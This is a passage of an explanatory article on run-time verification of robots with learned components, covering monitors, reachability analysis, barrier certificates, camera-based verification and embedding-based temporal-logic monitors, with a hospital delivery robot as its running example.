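# Using run-time evidence to verify learning robots in closed loop with their environment

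## What does it mean to verify a learning robot while it runs?

Run-time verification checks a system against a precisely stated requirement while the system is working, using a record of what it does. Computer scientists developed it for software around the turn of the century, and roboticists later adopted it for machines that move among people. It is particularly appealing for robots with machine-learned parts. The behaviour of such a robot depends on surroundings that no model fully captures, so engineers can rarely prove before deployment that it will always be safe. Observations from the deployed robot therefore become an important part of the evidence.

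A hospital might use a robot that drives itself to deliver medicines along corridors it shares with patients, visitors and staff. The hospital's one rule for the robot is that whenever a person is within 1 m, it must drop below 0.3 m/s within 0.5 s. The rule is easy to understand, but checking whether the robot follows it is harder, partly because of how the robot works.

### The closed loop and its learned parts

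The delivery robot operates in a closed loop. Its cameras take an image of the corridor, software estimates from the image where people are, more software chooses a speed and direction, and the wheels turn. The robot's new position and the reactions of people nearby then determine the next image, so the robot's mistakes affect what it sees next. If it brakes late, a visitor may step back against the wall, and the next image shows a scene that would not have occurred if the robot had braked on time. Testing the software on separate photographs would miss this effect.

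Two parts of the loop are learned neural networks. One, trained on example images, estimates the positions of people. The other is the navigation policy, which maps what the robot observes to what it does. The remaining parts are conventional motor controllers, brakes, and wheel sensors that measure speed directly. The hospital's rule therefore combines the robot's own speed, which the robot measures well, with its distance to a person, which it has to infer through a trained network.

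*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a robot's controller once and deploying it as if learning were complete. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then stay fixed, but the robot's behaviour can still change from one hour to the next. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) lists three places where a robot can hold recent experience without any lasting change to its network: a short numerical summary that feeds into the policy, a set of temporary weights that the robot later discards, and the raw history of recent observations and actions. A legged robot that uses the raw history can walk better after a few early falls, then lose the improvement once those falls drop out of the history.

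A robot that keeps learning in use is a different case. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, defines a continual learner as an agent that keeps adapting its policy indefinitely in search of a better one, instead of settling on one policy for all future actions. Much current practice falls between these two. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots runs the current policy, and records of their attempts and any human interventions are added to a growing data store. Training on that data updates the policy, and the fleet receives the new version. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a more cautious cycle, in which developers update the model offline and release it only after it passes checks on new tasks, old tasks and safety constraints.

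Verifying a learning robot requires knowing which policy each piece of evidence is about. If the delivery robot's network is fixed, every delivery since installation is evidence about the same policy. If the manufacturer updates the network each Sunday, last week's deliveries are evidence about a policy the robot no longer has. If the robot updates the network itself while moving, the policy can change halfway down a corridor. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes more generally that safety and timeliness properties observed at design time may stop holding once a system learns from new data during operation.

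### Traces, properties and monitors

A trace is the time-ordered record of states or observations from one run. The delivery robot's trace might record, ten times a second, the time, the robot's speed and the estimated distance to the nearest person. A property is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, defines a property more abstractly as the set of all acceptable traces, and the written specification is only one way of describing that set.

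In the hospital's rule, let d(t) be the distance to the nearest person at time t, and v(t) the robot's speed. A trace satisfies the rule if, for every time t with d(t) ≤ 1 m, there is some time s between t and t + 0.5 s at which v(s) < 0.3 m/s. Engineers usually write such conditions in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Suppose that a nurse steps out of a doorway 12.0 s into a delivery, 0.9 m from a robot travelling at 0.8 m/s. If the speed falls to 0.28 m/s by 12.4 s and stays there until the nurse has gone past, the encounter satisfies the rule. If the speed is still 0.4 m/s at 12.5 s, the robot has broken the rule, whatever it does later in the delivery.

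A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the property holds, fails or is still undecided. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it more generally as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor may work online, during the run, or offline, on a stored recording. The monitor for the hospital's rule needs little more than a timer. The timer starts when a person is within 1 m and the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s or faster, resets when the speed falls below 0.3 m/s, and triggers an alarm if it reaches 0.5 s.

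Run-time verification means checking a formally stated property on a system's actual execution. In Leucker and Schallhart's account, it covers only detection. The monitor does not itself repair or interrupt anything, although other components may act on its verdict. Bartocci and colleagues warn that researchers disagree on how "runtime verification" differs from "runtime monitoring", and some reserve one of the terms for methods that also intervene.

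The timer does not refer to neural networks, which is much of the method's appeal. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, argues that testing and symbolic analysis both need new techniques before they can handle learned components, whereas run-time verification does not. That holds for the timer but not fully for its input, because the timer is only as reliable as the distances in the trace, and those come from a learned component. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives a small formal example of a system in which an error can occur but the observer sees exactly the same signals before it, during it and at all times afterwards, so no monitor can detect it. Similarly, if the delivery robot's perception network misses a patient in a pale gown against a pale wall, and no other sensor detects the patient, the trace shows an empty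 corridor and the monitor reports no violation.

### Proof, testing and anomaly detection

A design-time proof covers every possible run of a system. In model checking, the automatic form of such proof, engineers build a mathematical model of the system and a program determines whether all of the model's possible runs satisfy the property. Run-time verification checks only whether one observed run satisfies it, which is a much easier problem. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for systems and properties that finite automata (simple state machines) can describe. Deciding whether all of one automaton's behaviours are also behaviours of another is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether an automaton accepts a single given trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, and all problems in that class have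 fast algorithms.

A second advantage, which matters more for robots, is that a monitor checks the real robot in the real corridor and can do so even when no model exists. A proof applies to a model, which may differ from the real corridor. However, a monitor can only check deliveries as they happen, while a proof also covers future deliveries if its assumptions hold.

Testing also examines a limited number of runs, and Leucker and Schallhart describe run-time verification as a form of passive testing. Testers choose the situations, for instance by pushing a dummy into the robot's path at various speeds. A monitor checks whatever situations arise in the ward, including ones no tester thought of, for as long as the robot works. But testers can mark the floor and measure the true distance to the dummy, while a monitor in the ward has no such measurement to check against. *Science of Safe AI*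 (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, names this lack of ground truth as the main limitation of run-time monitoring. It also faults testing for offering no formal guarantees and formal proof for scaling badly.

Anomaly detection differs from run-time verification, although both use a program that monitors the robot and raises alarms. An anomaly detector measures how unusual the current situation is, typically by comparing the camera image, or the network's internal activity, with what occurred in training. It does this without any statement of what the robot must do. As Rueß points out, a detector that measures distance from the training data reports zero uncertainty on a training image even if the network's output for that image is wrong. A detector can also raise an alarm when the robot is behaving correctly. For example, newly polished floors might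 make every image look unusual while the robot still slows down for people as it should. An unusual image is a reason to trust the perception network less, but the hospital's rule is about speed near people, and a robot can break that rule even when the image is ordinary.

Anomaly detectors have a practical advantage because nobody has to write down the property. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) classify them as monitors with implicit specifications, along with monitors that recognise known failure states and monitors that query a large vision-language model. They report that such methods already work on real one-armed and two-armed manipulators, but that applying more general and precise notions of correctness to robots this complex is still a research goal.

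### What run-time observations are good for

Engineers can put the delivery robot's observations to four uses:

- **Judging this run.** The monitor reads the speeds and distances from the current delivery and reports whether the robot slowed in time for the nurse.
- **Predicting its continuation.** From the robot's present speed and a visitor's walking direction, a program estimates whether the robot is about to break the rule, while there is still time to brake.
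- **Testing the model behind a proof.** If a proof assumes that the brakes always achieve a certain deceleration, the wheel sensors can show that on a freshly mopped floor they do not.
- **Estimating how often future runs will fail.** The hospital counts violations over several months of deliveries and works out from them how many to expect next month.

Only the first of these is run-time verification in the strict sense, and a pass verifies only the run that was checked. AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, a practical guide from an Austrian research institute, explains that because the analysis covers individual traces, it cannot by itself give confidence that the system is correct.

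Any wider claim needs a further argument that connects the runs in the record to the runs in question. A thousand clean deliveries are good evidence about tonight's delivery if tonight's corridors, people and lighting resemble those in the record, but much weaker evidence if they all took place by day. If the robot learns in use, the policy that produced the clean record must also be the one now driving, or the engineers must show why the record carries over to its successor. The monitor's verdict on a single delivery does not depend on whether the policy has changed, because the timer works the same way however new the policy is.

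### From software to robots with learned parts

Programmers have long built watchdogs and other checks into running systems, but run-time verification became a field under that name with a workshop in 2001. Bartocci and colleagues note that the workshop grew into an annual conference in 2010. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu did some of the early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, where they checked Java programs against temporal-logic specifications by analysing single executions. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart expected the method to become important for systems that adapt to their environment, because such systems are hard to analyse before they run.

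Roşu also helped bring the method to robots. In *ROSRV*, Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built a monitoring framework for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform on which a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels. ROSRV places monitors between the programs, so that each message passes through a monitor before it arrives, without changes to ROS or the robot's own software. They tested it on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could, as delivered, fire at the vehicle itself. Their monitor read the tilt of the gun turret and discarded the trigger message whenever the gun pointed at the vehicle. With more than ten programs running, monitoring delayed messages by a few milliseconds. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that all monitors ran in a single process, which might not scale, and that nobody had proved that the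 generated monitors enforced the intended properties.

Later tools extended the idea to more of what robot programs do. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) added monitoring of services, which are ROS's request-and-reply exchanges. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, added long-running tasks such as driving to a destination. On a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm, their monitor allowed driving only while the arm was in a safe position, and refused new arm movements while the robot drove. They also found that stopping such a task is more complicated than stopping the LandShark's trigger. Blocking the message that reports the task's progress only hides the progress while the robot carries on, so the monitor has to send a proper cancellation.

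The rules in these robot demonstrations concern quantities that the software can read more or less directly, such as the angle of a turret or the position of an arm. The hospital's rule does not, and neither do most rules about people. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case, using monitors that receive only images and must infer distances and speeds from them. Such a monitor contains a trained network, which will sometimes be wrong. It therefore reports a lower bound on the margin by which the trace satisfies the property, and the bound is correct with a probability that the designers choose in advance. On recorded driving data from Waymo, the self-driving car company, the bounds were correct at least as often as the chosen probability required.

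## Why not prove the property before deployment?

A design-time proof would cover future deliveries, including encounters that leave a monitor no time to react. Researchers have produced such proofs for machines with learned controllers, but mostly for small networks, simple motion and short periods. If the robot uses cameras, the hardest assumption to justify is about what the images will look like.

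### One network or the whole loop

Open-loop verification proves a claim about one network's inputs and outputs. For the delivery robot, an engineer might prove that the navigation network commands a speed below 0.3 m/s whenever it receives a distance below 1 m. Even if this is true, the robot could still break the hospital's rule, because the brakes might take longer than 0.5 s to reach the commanded speed. Closed-loop verification proves a claim about every trace that the network, the robot's body and the surroundings can produce together.

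Work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has shown that this gap matters in practice. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose turns. Much of the research on these networks concerns open-loop properties, for example that the system commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They worked backwards from states in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart to find which earlier states could lead there. Even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant response to commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found cases in which the original system leads to a collision.

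A closed-loop proof needs a model of how the state changes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the loop as

x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and u(x) is the network's command. F describes how the state changes without a command, and B describes how commands affect it. ε is a bounded disturbance, and δ is the length of a time step. The system is safe over T steps if every trajectory from the permitted start states reaches a goal and none enters an unsafe state. The hospital's rule fits this form if the state includes the monitor's timer, because any state in which 0.5 s have passed and the robot is still too fast can then be classed as unsafe.

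### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates which states the system could be in at each step. It treats whole sets of states at once, because there are infinitely many possible starting points:

1. Choose a start set that contains every state in which the robot might begin.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output for all states in that set.
3. Combine those bounds with the motion model to find a set that contains every possible next state.
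4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set, until the chosen time limit.

Calculating the exact sets of states the robot can reach usually takes too long, so the analysis encloses them in larger sets with simpler shapes, such as boxes. This is called over-approximation. If the larger sets contain no unsafe state, the robot cannot reach one. If they do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the robot might never reach it.

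The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the delivery robot has 0.6 m of free space on each side and starts within 0.2 m of the middle of the corridor. Let x be its offset from the middle in metres. At each step the network commands a sideways shift of u = −0.5x, which halves the offset.

A simple analysis bounds the command and the motion separately. The command u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the current offset x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so adding the two ranges puts the next offset between −0.3 and 0.3. The value 0.3 comes from pairing an offset of 0.2 with a shift of 0.1 in the same direction. That pair cannot occur because the network always steers towards the middle, but this analysis cannot exclude it because it ignores how the command depends on the offset. A better analysis keeps that relationship. The last column is based on such an analysis, which is assumed to establish only that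 u is within 0.01 of −0.5x.

| Step | True offset (m) | Separate bounds (m) | Relationship kept (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.200 | ±0.200 | ±0.200 |
| 1 | ±0.100 | ±0.300 | ±0.110 |
| 2 | ±0.050 | ±0.450 | ±0.065 |
| 3 | ±0.025 | ±0.675 | ±0.043 |

By the third step, the simple analysis can no longer rule out a collision with the wall, even though the robot has been moving away from it the whole time.

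*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) reports the same effect for a simulated body whose acceleration is controlled by a network of ten neurons. A method that analysed the network and the motion separately produced a region roughly 650,000 times too large by area. Analysing them together reduced the factor to about 1,600, and splitting the start set into 16 pieces reduced it to about 35, which took a quarter of a second. Splitting takes much more computation when the state has many variables, because halving the range of each of ten variables gives 1,024 pieces.

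Properties are also harder to prove for faster controllers. A robot that updates its commands more often usually steers better, but the analysis needs more steps to cover the same period, and each step adds error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that raising the control frequency therefore shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe.

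Verification tools are improving. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines the forward calculation with a backward one that starts from the goal or the unsafe states. The method significantly outperformed earlier tools on a set of benchmarks. But *Closing the Loop*, published six months later, still describes scalability as the central obstacle. According to that paper, the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems, even when the controller receives the exact state instead of camera images.

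### Barrier certificates

A reachability proof over 200 steps leaves step 201 open. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every start state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

To get from a start state to an unsafe one, the system would have to cross the boundary where B is zero, and the third condition prevents this. In the corridor, the boundary might be two lines, each 0.4 m from the middle. If the robot always moves inwards when it is on either line, it never reaches the wall.

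The difficulty is finding a suitable B. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, fitted a candidate B to simulated runs, then used an automatic solver to search for states where it violated the conditions. Each counterexample led to another simulation and a new candidate. They proved that a model car driving at constant speed stays within a safe region around its path, and their method could handle controllers with a thousand neurons. However, the controller received the car's exact distance and angle from the path, and they had not yet tried the method on a real vehicle design.

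### What cameras add

If the robot is controlled using camera images, the proof also needs a model of which images each state can produce. No equation gives the image of a corridor from the robot's position alone, because the image also depends on lighting, clothing, furniture and much else. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically, so the paper replaces it with the set that a particular generative network can produce for a car 5 m ahead. A verification tool can analyse this second set.

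In the proof, the generative network replaces the camera. Its inputs are the state and latent variables, which are numbers representing everything else that affects the image. Cai and colleagues reduced over-approximation by treating several turns of the loop as one large network, which preserves relationships between states and commands, as in the table's last column. On a simulated taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

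Latent variables also make it unclear what range of conditions a proof covers, because they have no physical meaning in the usual generative networks. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed them, so that each state produces exactly one image. This made the calculated sets much tighter on four simulated control tasks, each lasting 20 steps. Image generation and processing still caused 67% to 78% of the remaining over-approximation on average. However, a model with one image per state cannot represent a change in lighting.

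Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restored the variation but gave it a physical meaning. Their world model, a small network that generates images of the scene, takes the state and the height of the sun as inputs. They verified one task, in which a simulated car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and updates its braking 20 times a second for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 s. They divided the start states into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one:

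| Image model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' grayscale generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Same generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New colour world model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Almost all of the unresolved colour cells had not yet been analysed. The large number of unsafe cells is weak evidence against the controller, because no controller could stop in time from roughly a third of the start states. At the model's maximum deceleration of 7.93 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. The computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the grayscale system and has taken 550 so far for the colour one. Akinwande and colleagues also built a world model for the taxiing aircraft but did not verify that system.

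These results are proofs about a car whose camera has been replaced by the image model. They carry over to a real car if, at every step, the real image leads to a command within the range that the proof allowed for. The image model cannot produce every image the camera might record, so the proofs do not guarantee this. The colour model's images have 32 × 32 pixels, and the only condition it varies is the sun's height, from 0° to 90°. It was trained on images from a driving simulator. On simulator images not used in training, it scored 0.82 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, so it does not reproduce even the simulator exactly. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera.

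An image model for the hospital would have to cover far more, including patients in gowns, visitors with pushchairs, reflections on a wet floor, and people who move. This work gives no evidence that such a model is close, and no method for showing that it is complete.

### Why no procedure works for every robot

Better tools will extend the range of robots that engineers can verify, but no tool can determine for every robot whether it has the property. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves this by adapting Rice's theorem, a classical result about computer programs. In the paper's model, a robot endlessly repeats a cycle of sensing, a limited amount of computing, and acting. A semantic property is a condition on the resulting infinite record of inputs and actions, and a robot has the property if every record it can generate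 meets the condition.

The theorem states that no algorithm can examine any robot's program and always decide correctly whether the robot has a given property. It requires several assumptions:

- Some robots have the property and others do not.
- A period of idling does not cancel a later violation. If idling forever is itself a violation, earlier activity does not excuse it.
- Engineers can combine any robot's program with one that idles while it runs a background calculation.
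- The robots can perform any computation that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory could, either on board or through a remote service.

The hospital's rule satisfies the first two assumptions and illustrates the proof. For any computer program, we can build a robot that stands still while running the program in the background and starts speeding past people if the program finishes. This robot breaks the rule if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether any given robot obeys the rule could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

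The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular robots. If the background program is a simple endless loop, it is easy to prove that the robot will stand still forever. The theorem also does not apply to reachability tools, because it concerns algorithms that must always answer yes or no, and these tools may return "unresolved". The controllers in the proofs above perform only a fixed calculation to choose each command, so they have no open-ended background program. For these systems, the practical obstacles are computing time and the quality of the models.

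Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", programs meant to stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This seems too broad. Their theorems are about judging everything a robot might ever do, and a monitor can block one forbidden action without judging all of the robot's possible behavior. The LandShark's monitor did this when the gun pointed at the vehicle.

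### The form of every proof

All of these proofs have the same form: if the stated assumptions hold, the property holds. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a simple example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, the sign is at m, and the brakes provide a deceleration b. The theorem assumes that the car can still stop in time at the start, so v² ≤ 2b(m − x). It also assumes that the car makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate at its maximum rate A only if

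2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This condition ensures that the car will still have room to stop after accelerating for ε seconds. Therefore, x ≤ m always holds, however many decisions the car makes.

Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most proofs of this kind. The first is that the system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the position of the sign, to within a known error. The second is that the designers know what actions every agent, including people and vehicles, might take. The third is that the motion model accurately predicts the effects of those actions. In a hospital, the first assumption depends on a trained perception network, the second on how patients and visitors behave, and the third on the brakes and the floor.

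If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees how the robot will behave. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 0.8 m/s. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 0.32 m to stop, but on a freshly mopped floor that reduces the deceleration to 0.4 m/s², it needs 0.8 m. A proof that assumed 1 m/s² doesn't show that the robot will stop in time on the wet floor.

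## What makes a property semantically meaningful, and how can sensor data show whether it holds?

A monitor can check whether the robot stopped in time, regardless of what a proof assumed about the floor. It needs a property that people care about and a way to evaluate that property from sensor data. A property is semantically meaningful if it concerns objects, people or events in the world. One example is "the robot never touches a person". Many researchers who verify neural networks instead study properties of a network's inputs and outputs, such as the common requirement that the output stay the same when the pixels of an image change slightly.

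### Stable outputs and safe behaviour

For a network f, an image x and a tolerance ε, pixel robustness requires that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε

The robustness formula is easy to write down because it includes no term for people, but for the same reason a useless network can satisfy it. A network that reports an empty corridor for every image is perfectly robust, and a robot that relies on it will run into patients.

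More capable networks can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a patient in a pale gown stands against a pale wall, and the image differs from one of the empty corridor by less than ε at every pixel. A network that is robust around the image of the empty corridor must give the same output for both, so if that output is correct for the empty corridor, the network misses the patient.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this conflict with image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes that led people to label an image differently but provably left the classifier's output the same. They also found that defences against the better-known problem, in which a tiny change flips the output, made classifiers less accurate on changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded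 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes too much sensitivity to irrelevant changes and too little to relevant ones as complementary problems.

A robot can also be safe without a robust network. The network's distance estimate might jump from 0.9 m to 1.4 m when a few pixels change, but the robot might still never touch anyone because a separate laser scanner stops the wheels whenever anything comes within 0.5 m.

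In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to state and does not mention any learned component. They suggest that a formal specification for a learned component itself may be hard or even impossible to write.

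A property can also be too vague to check. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues point out in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) that "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels and neural activations mean nothing to people. The hospital's rule avoids both problems because it is about people but uses only distance, speed and time. Engineers must still decide whether to measure distance from the robot's edge or its centre, and whether a patient's drip stand counts as part of the patient, because each choice changes which traces satisfy the rule.

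### From the world to a predicate

Engineers build temporal properties from predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false at a given moment. The hospital's rule uses two predicates, "a person is within 1 m" and "the speed is below 0.3 m/s". In the standard formal model that Manganaris and colleagues describe, a labelling function maps each state of the system to the set of predicates that are true in it. When the nurse steps out of the doorway, that set contains the first predicate but not the second.

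A monitor for ordinary software can read the state from the computer's memory, but a monitor for a robot in a corridor has to estimate which predicates are true from observations such as camera images. If the estimate misses a person, the monitor can miss a violation, and if it includes a person who is not there, the monitor can raise a false alarm.

The most reliable predicates come directly from a measurement, as the one about speed does. In a simulator, a program can obtain every predicate this way. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, converts the raw state of a physics simulator into 52 named propositions and builds 20 specifications from them. It also filters out flickers in the propositions' truth values. To add another simulator, a programmer writes a new module that converts its state into the same propositions, and the specifications don't change.

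A real ward has no such readout, so unless everyone in it wears a tracking device, the distance to a person has to come from a system that recognises people.

### Detected objects

The usual choice is an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", with a confidence score. A tracker then gives each object a number that it keeps from frame to frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for stating properties of the resulting lists of objects. An STPL formula can refer to every object in a frame or to at least one, refer back to an earlier frame, and compare the distances, areas and overlaps of boxes. In this style, the hospital's rule would begin "always, for every object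 of class 'person' within 1 m", so the same formula would apply however many visitors were in the corridor.

STPL can also reveal a detector's errors when the correct labels are unknown. One requirement is that a new object receive a class within 1 s and keep it until it disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Between two frames 0.04 s apart, one object's label changed from cyclist to pedestrian, which violates the requirement whichever label was correct.

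This kind of instability can be dangerous. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. Several of the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software did not classify the pedestrian consistently and so could not predict their path.

Another of their requirements is that a confidently detected object may suddenly disappear from the middle of the image only if another object has hidden it. They used this requirement to check the labels supplied with KITTI and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. Checking one recording of 390 images took less than two seconds.

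Formulas that compare many objects take longer to check. A formula with three object variables has 5³ = 125 combinations to check in a frame with five objects. The STPL tool works on stored recordings, but in *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) presented a tool that monitors formulas in a related logic with spatial operators during the run. They connected it to ROS and the CARLA driving simulator, and used it to check object detectors and trackers.

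A network can also estimate a physical margin, such as clearance, without listing objects first. The monitor by Hoxha and colleagues does this and subtracts an allowance for error, so it can fail to confirm a condition that holds. In one setting on the Waymo data, there was always enough clear space ahead over the previous 0.4 s, and the monitor could confirm this 97% of the time. Another condition was true 62% of the time, but the monitor confirmed it only 33% of the time, and 9% of those confirmations were wrong. The researchers rendered the input images from the dataset as bird's-eye views, so the monitor did not have to recognise people in pictures from a car's own cameras.

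### Questions in words and example images

Detectors recognise a fixed list of classes. If the hospital adds a rule about spilled liquid, or about a robot arm that holds a vial, someone may have to train a new detector.

A vision-language model avoids this step because it accepts an image and a question in ordinary words. An engineer can write "Is the gripper holding the vial?", and a program converts the reply to yes or no. New predicates then take almost no effort to write, though each still needs testing. But a yes or no answer has no margin, so if missed hazards matter more than false alarms, engineers have no threshold to adjust unless the model also provides a usable probability.

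Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define predicates with example images instead. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) relies on an encoder, a trained network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings indicates how alike the scenes are. A typical ETL predicate works as follows:

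1. An engineer chooses one or more target images that show the condition, such as a gripper holding a vial.
2. The encoder converts them into target embeddings.
3. During the run, the encoder converts each new camera image into an embedding z.
4. The monitor calculates δ(z), the distance from z to the closest target embedding.
5. The predicate holds if δ(z) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold chosen in advance.

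Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" then combine these predicates into properties of a whole run.

The right distance measure depends on the encoder's training. Kapoor and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings, for encoders trained to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. For encoders trained to reconstruct images, they often prefer straight-line distance. They note that encoders trained on still images don't capture how a scene is changing. A world model's embeddings can capture this, because they depend on past observations and actions.

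In the paper's worked example, the target images show an object that the gripper has not grasped. The property is that this condition always holds, and the threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to closest target | Margin (0.409 − distance) | "Not grasped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | holds |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | holds |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | holds |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | fails |

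The condition must hold in every frame, so the robustness of the run is its smallest margin, −0.018. (The paper gives −0.019, probably because of rounding.) Because this value is negative, the run violates the property. This verdict is correct, because the gripper has grasped the object in frame 15.

However, the margin has no physical unit. A reading of −0.2 m from a clearance monitor means that the robot was 20 cm too close, but a margin of −0.018 between embeddings has no such interpretation, and a threshold of 0.43 would have reversed the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these predicates.

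### What it means for the monitor to be correct

Kapoor and colleagues define correctness by comparison with an ideal monitor that knows the true state. Let ω be the property of the true states, and let φ be the ETL formula that is meant to express it. The camera and encoder together turn each state s into an embedding η(s). The ETL monitor is semantically correct if, for every possible run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and every time t,

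η(s₀), …, η(s_t) satisfies φ exactly when s₀, …, s_t satisfies ω

This condition is hard to meet. If two states have the same embedding but a person is within 1 m in only one of them, no choice of target images, distance or threshold can give the right answer for both. The embeddings could match because the person is outside the camera's view, or because the encoder discards the details that distinguish the person from the wall.

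Nobody can test every possible run. Kapoor and colleagues instead measured how closely ETL matched the truth on runs for which they had the true state or separate labels. Three of their measures need defining:

- **Precision** is the fraction of the monitor's detections that are correct.
- **Recall** is the fraction of true cases that the monitor detects.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 1 for a perfect monitor.

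They also compared two ways to choose the threshold. One maximises F1 on labelled runs. The other is more cautious and uses conformal prediction, which bounds the error on a new run using the errors on held-out runs. It is meant to detect every true case in at least 90% of new runs, if these resemble the held-out ones. Both methods need labels that show when the predicate is actually true, so the hospital still has to collect labelled runs even though the example images save it from training a detector.

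### Simulated navigation

The first test used 100 simulated runs of a small car in a square area, with 40% reserved for choosing thresholds. The monitor had to recognise when the car was near a goal in one corner and when it was near an obstacle in another. With the first threshold, F1 was 0.85 for the goal and 0.80 for the obstacle. In every test run, the monitor also correctly judged whether the car had visited two goals in the required order.

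Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor was correct in more than 96% of frames. High accuracy was easy to reach because the car was rarely near either place. Their figures for the goal imply that the car was near it in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always output "no" would have been correct about 95% of the time.

The cautious threshold was intended to raise recall at the expense of precision. It did so for the goal, where recall rose from 0.83 to 0.93 and precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79. This trade is undesirable for a goal, because a monitor that detects the goal too readily may report success when the car has not arrived. More detections are useful for the obstacle, where a missed case could mean a collision, but the cautious threshold slightly lowered obstacle recall, from 0.94 to 0.92. Obstacle precision was about 0.70 with either threshold, so roughly three in ten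 obstacle detections were false.

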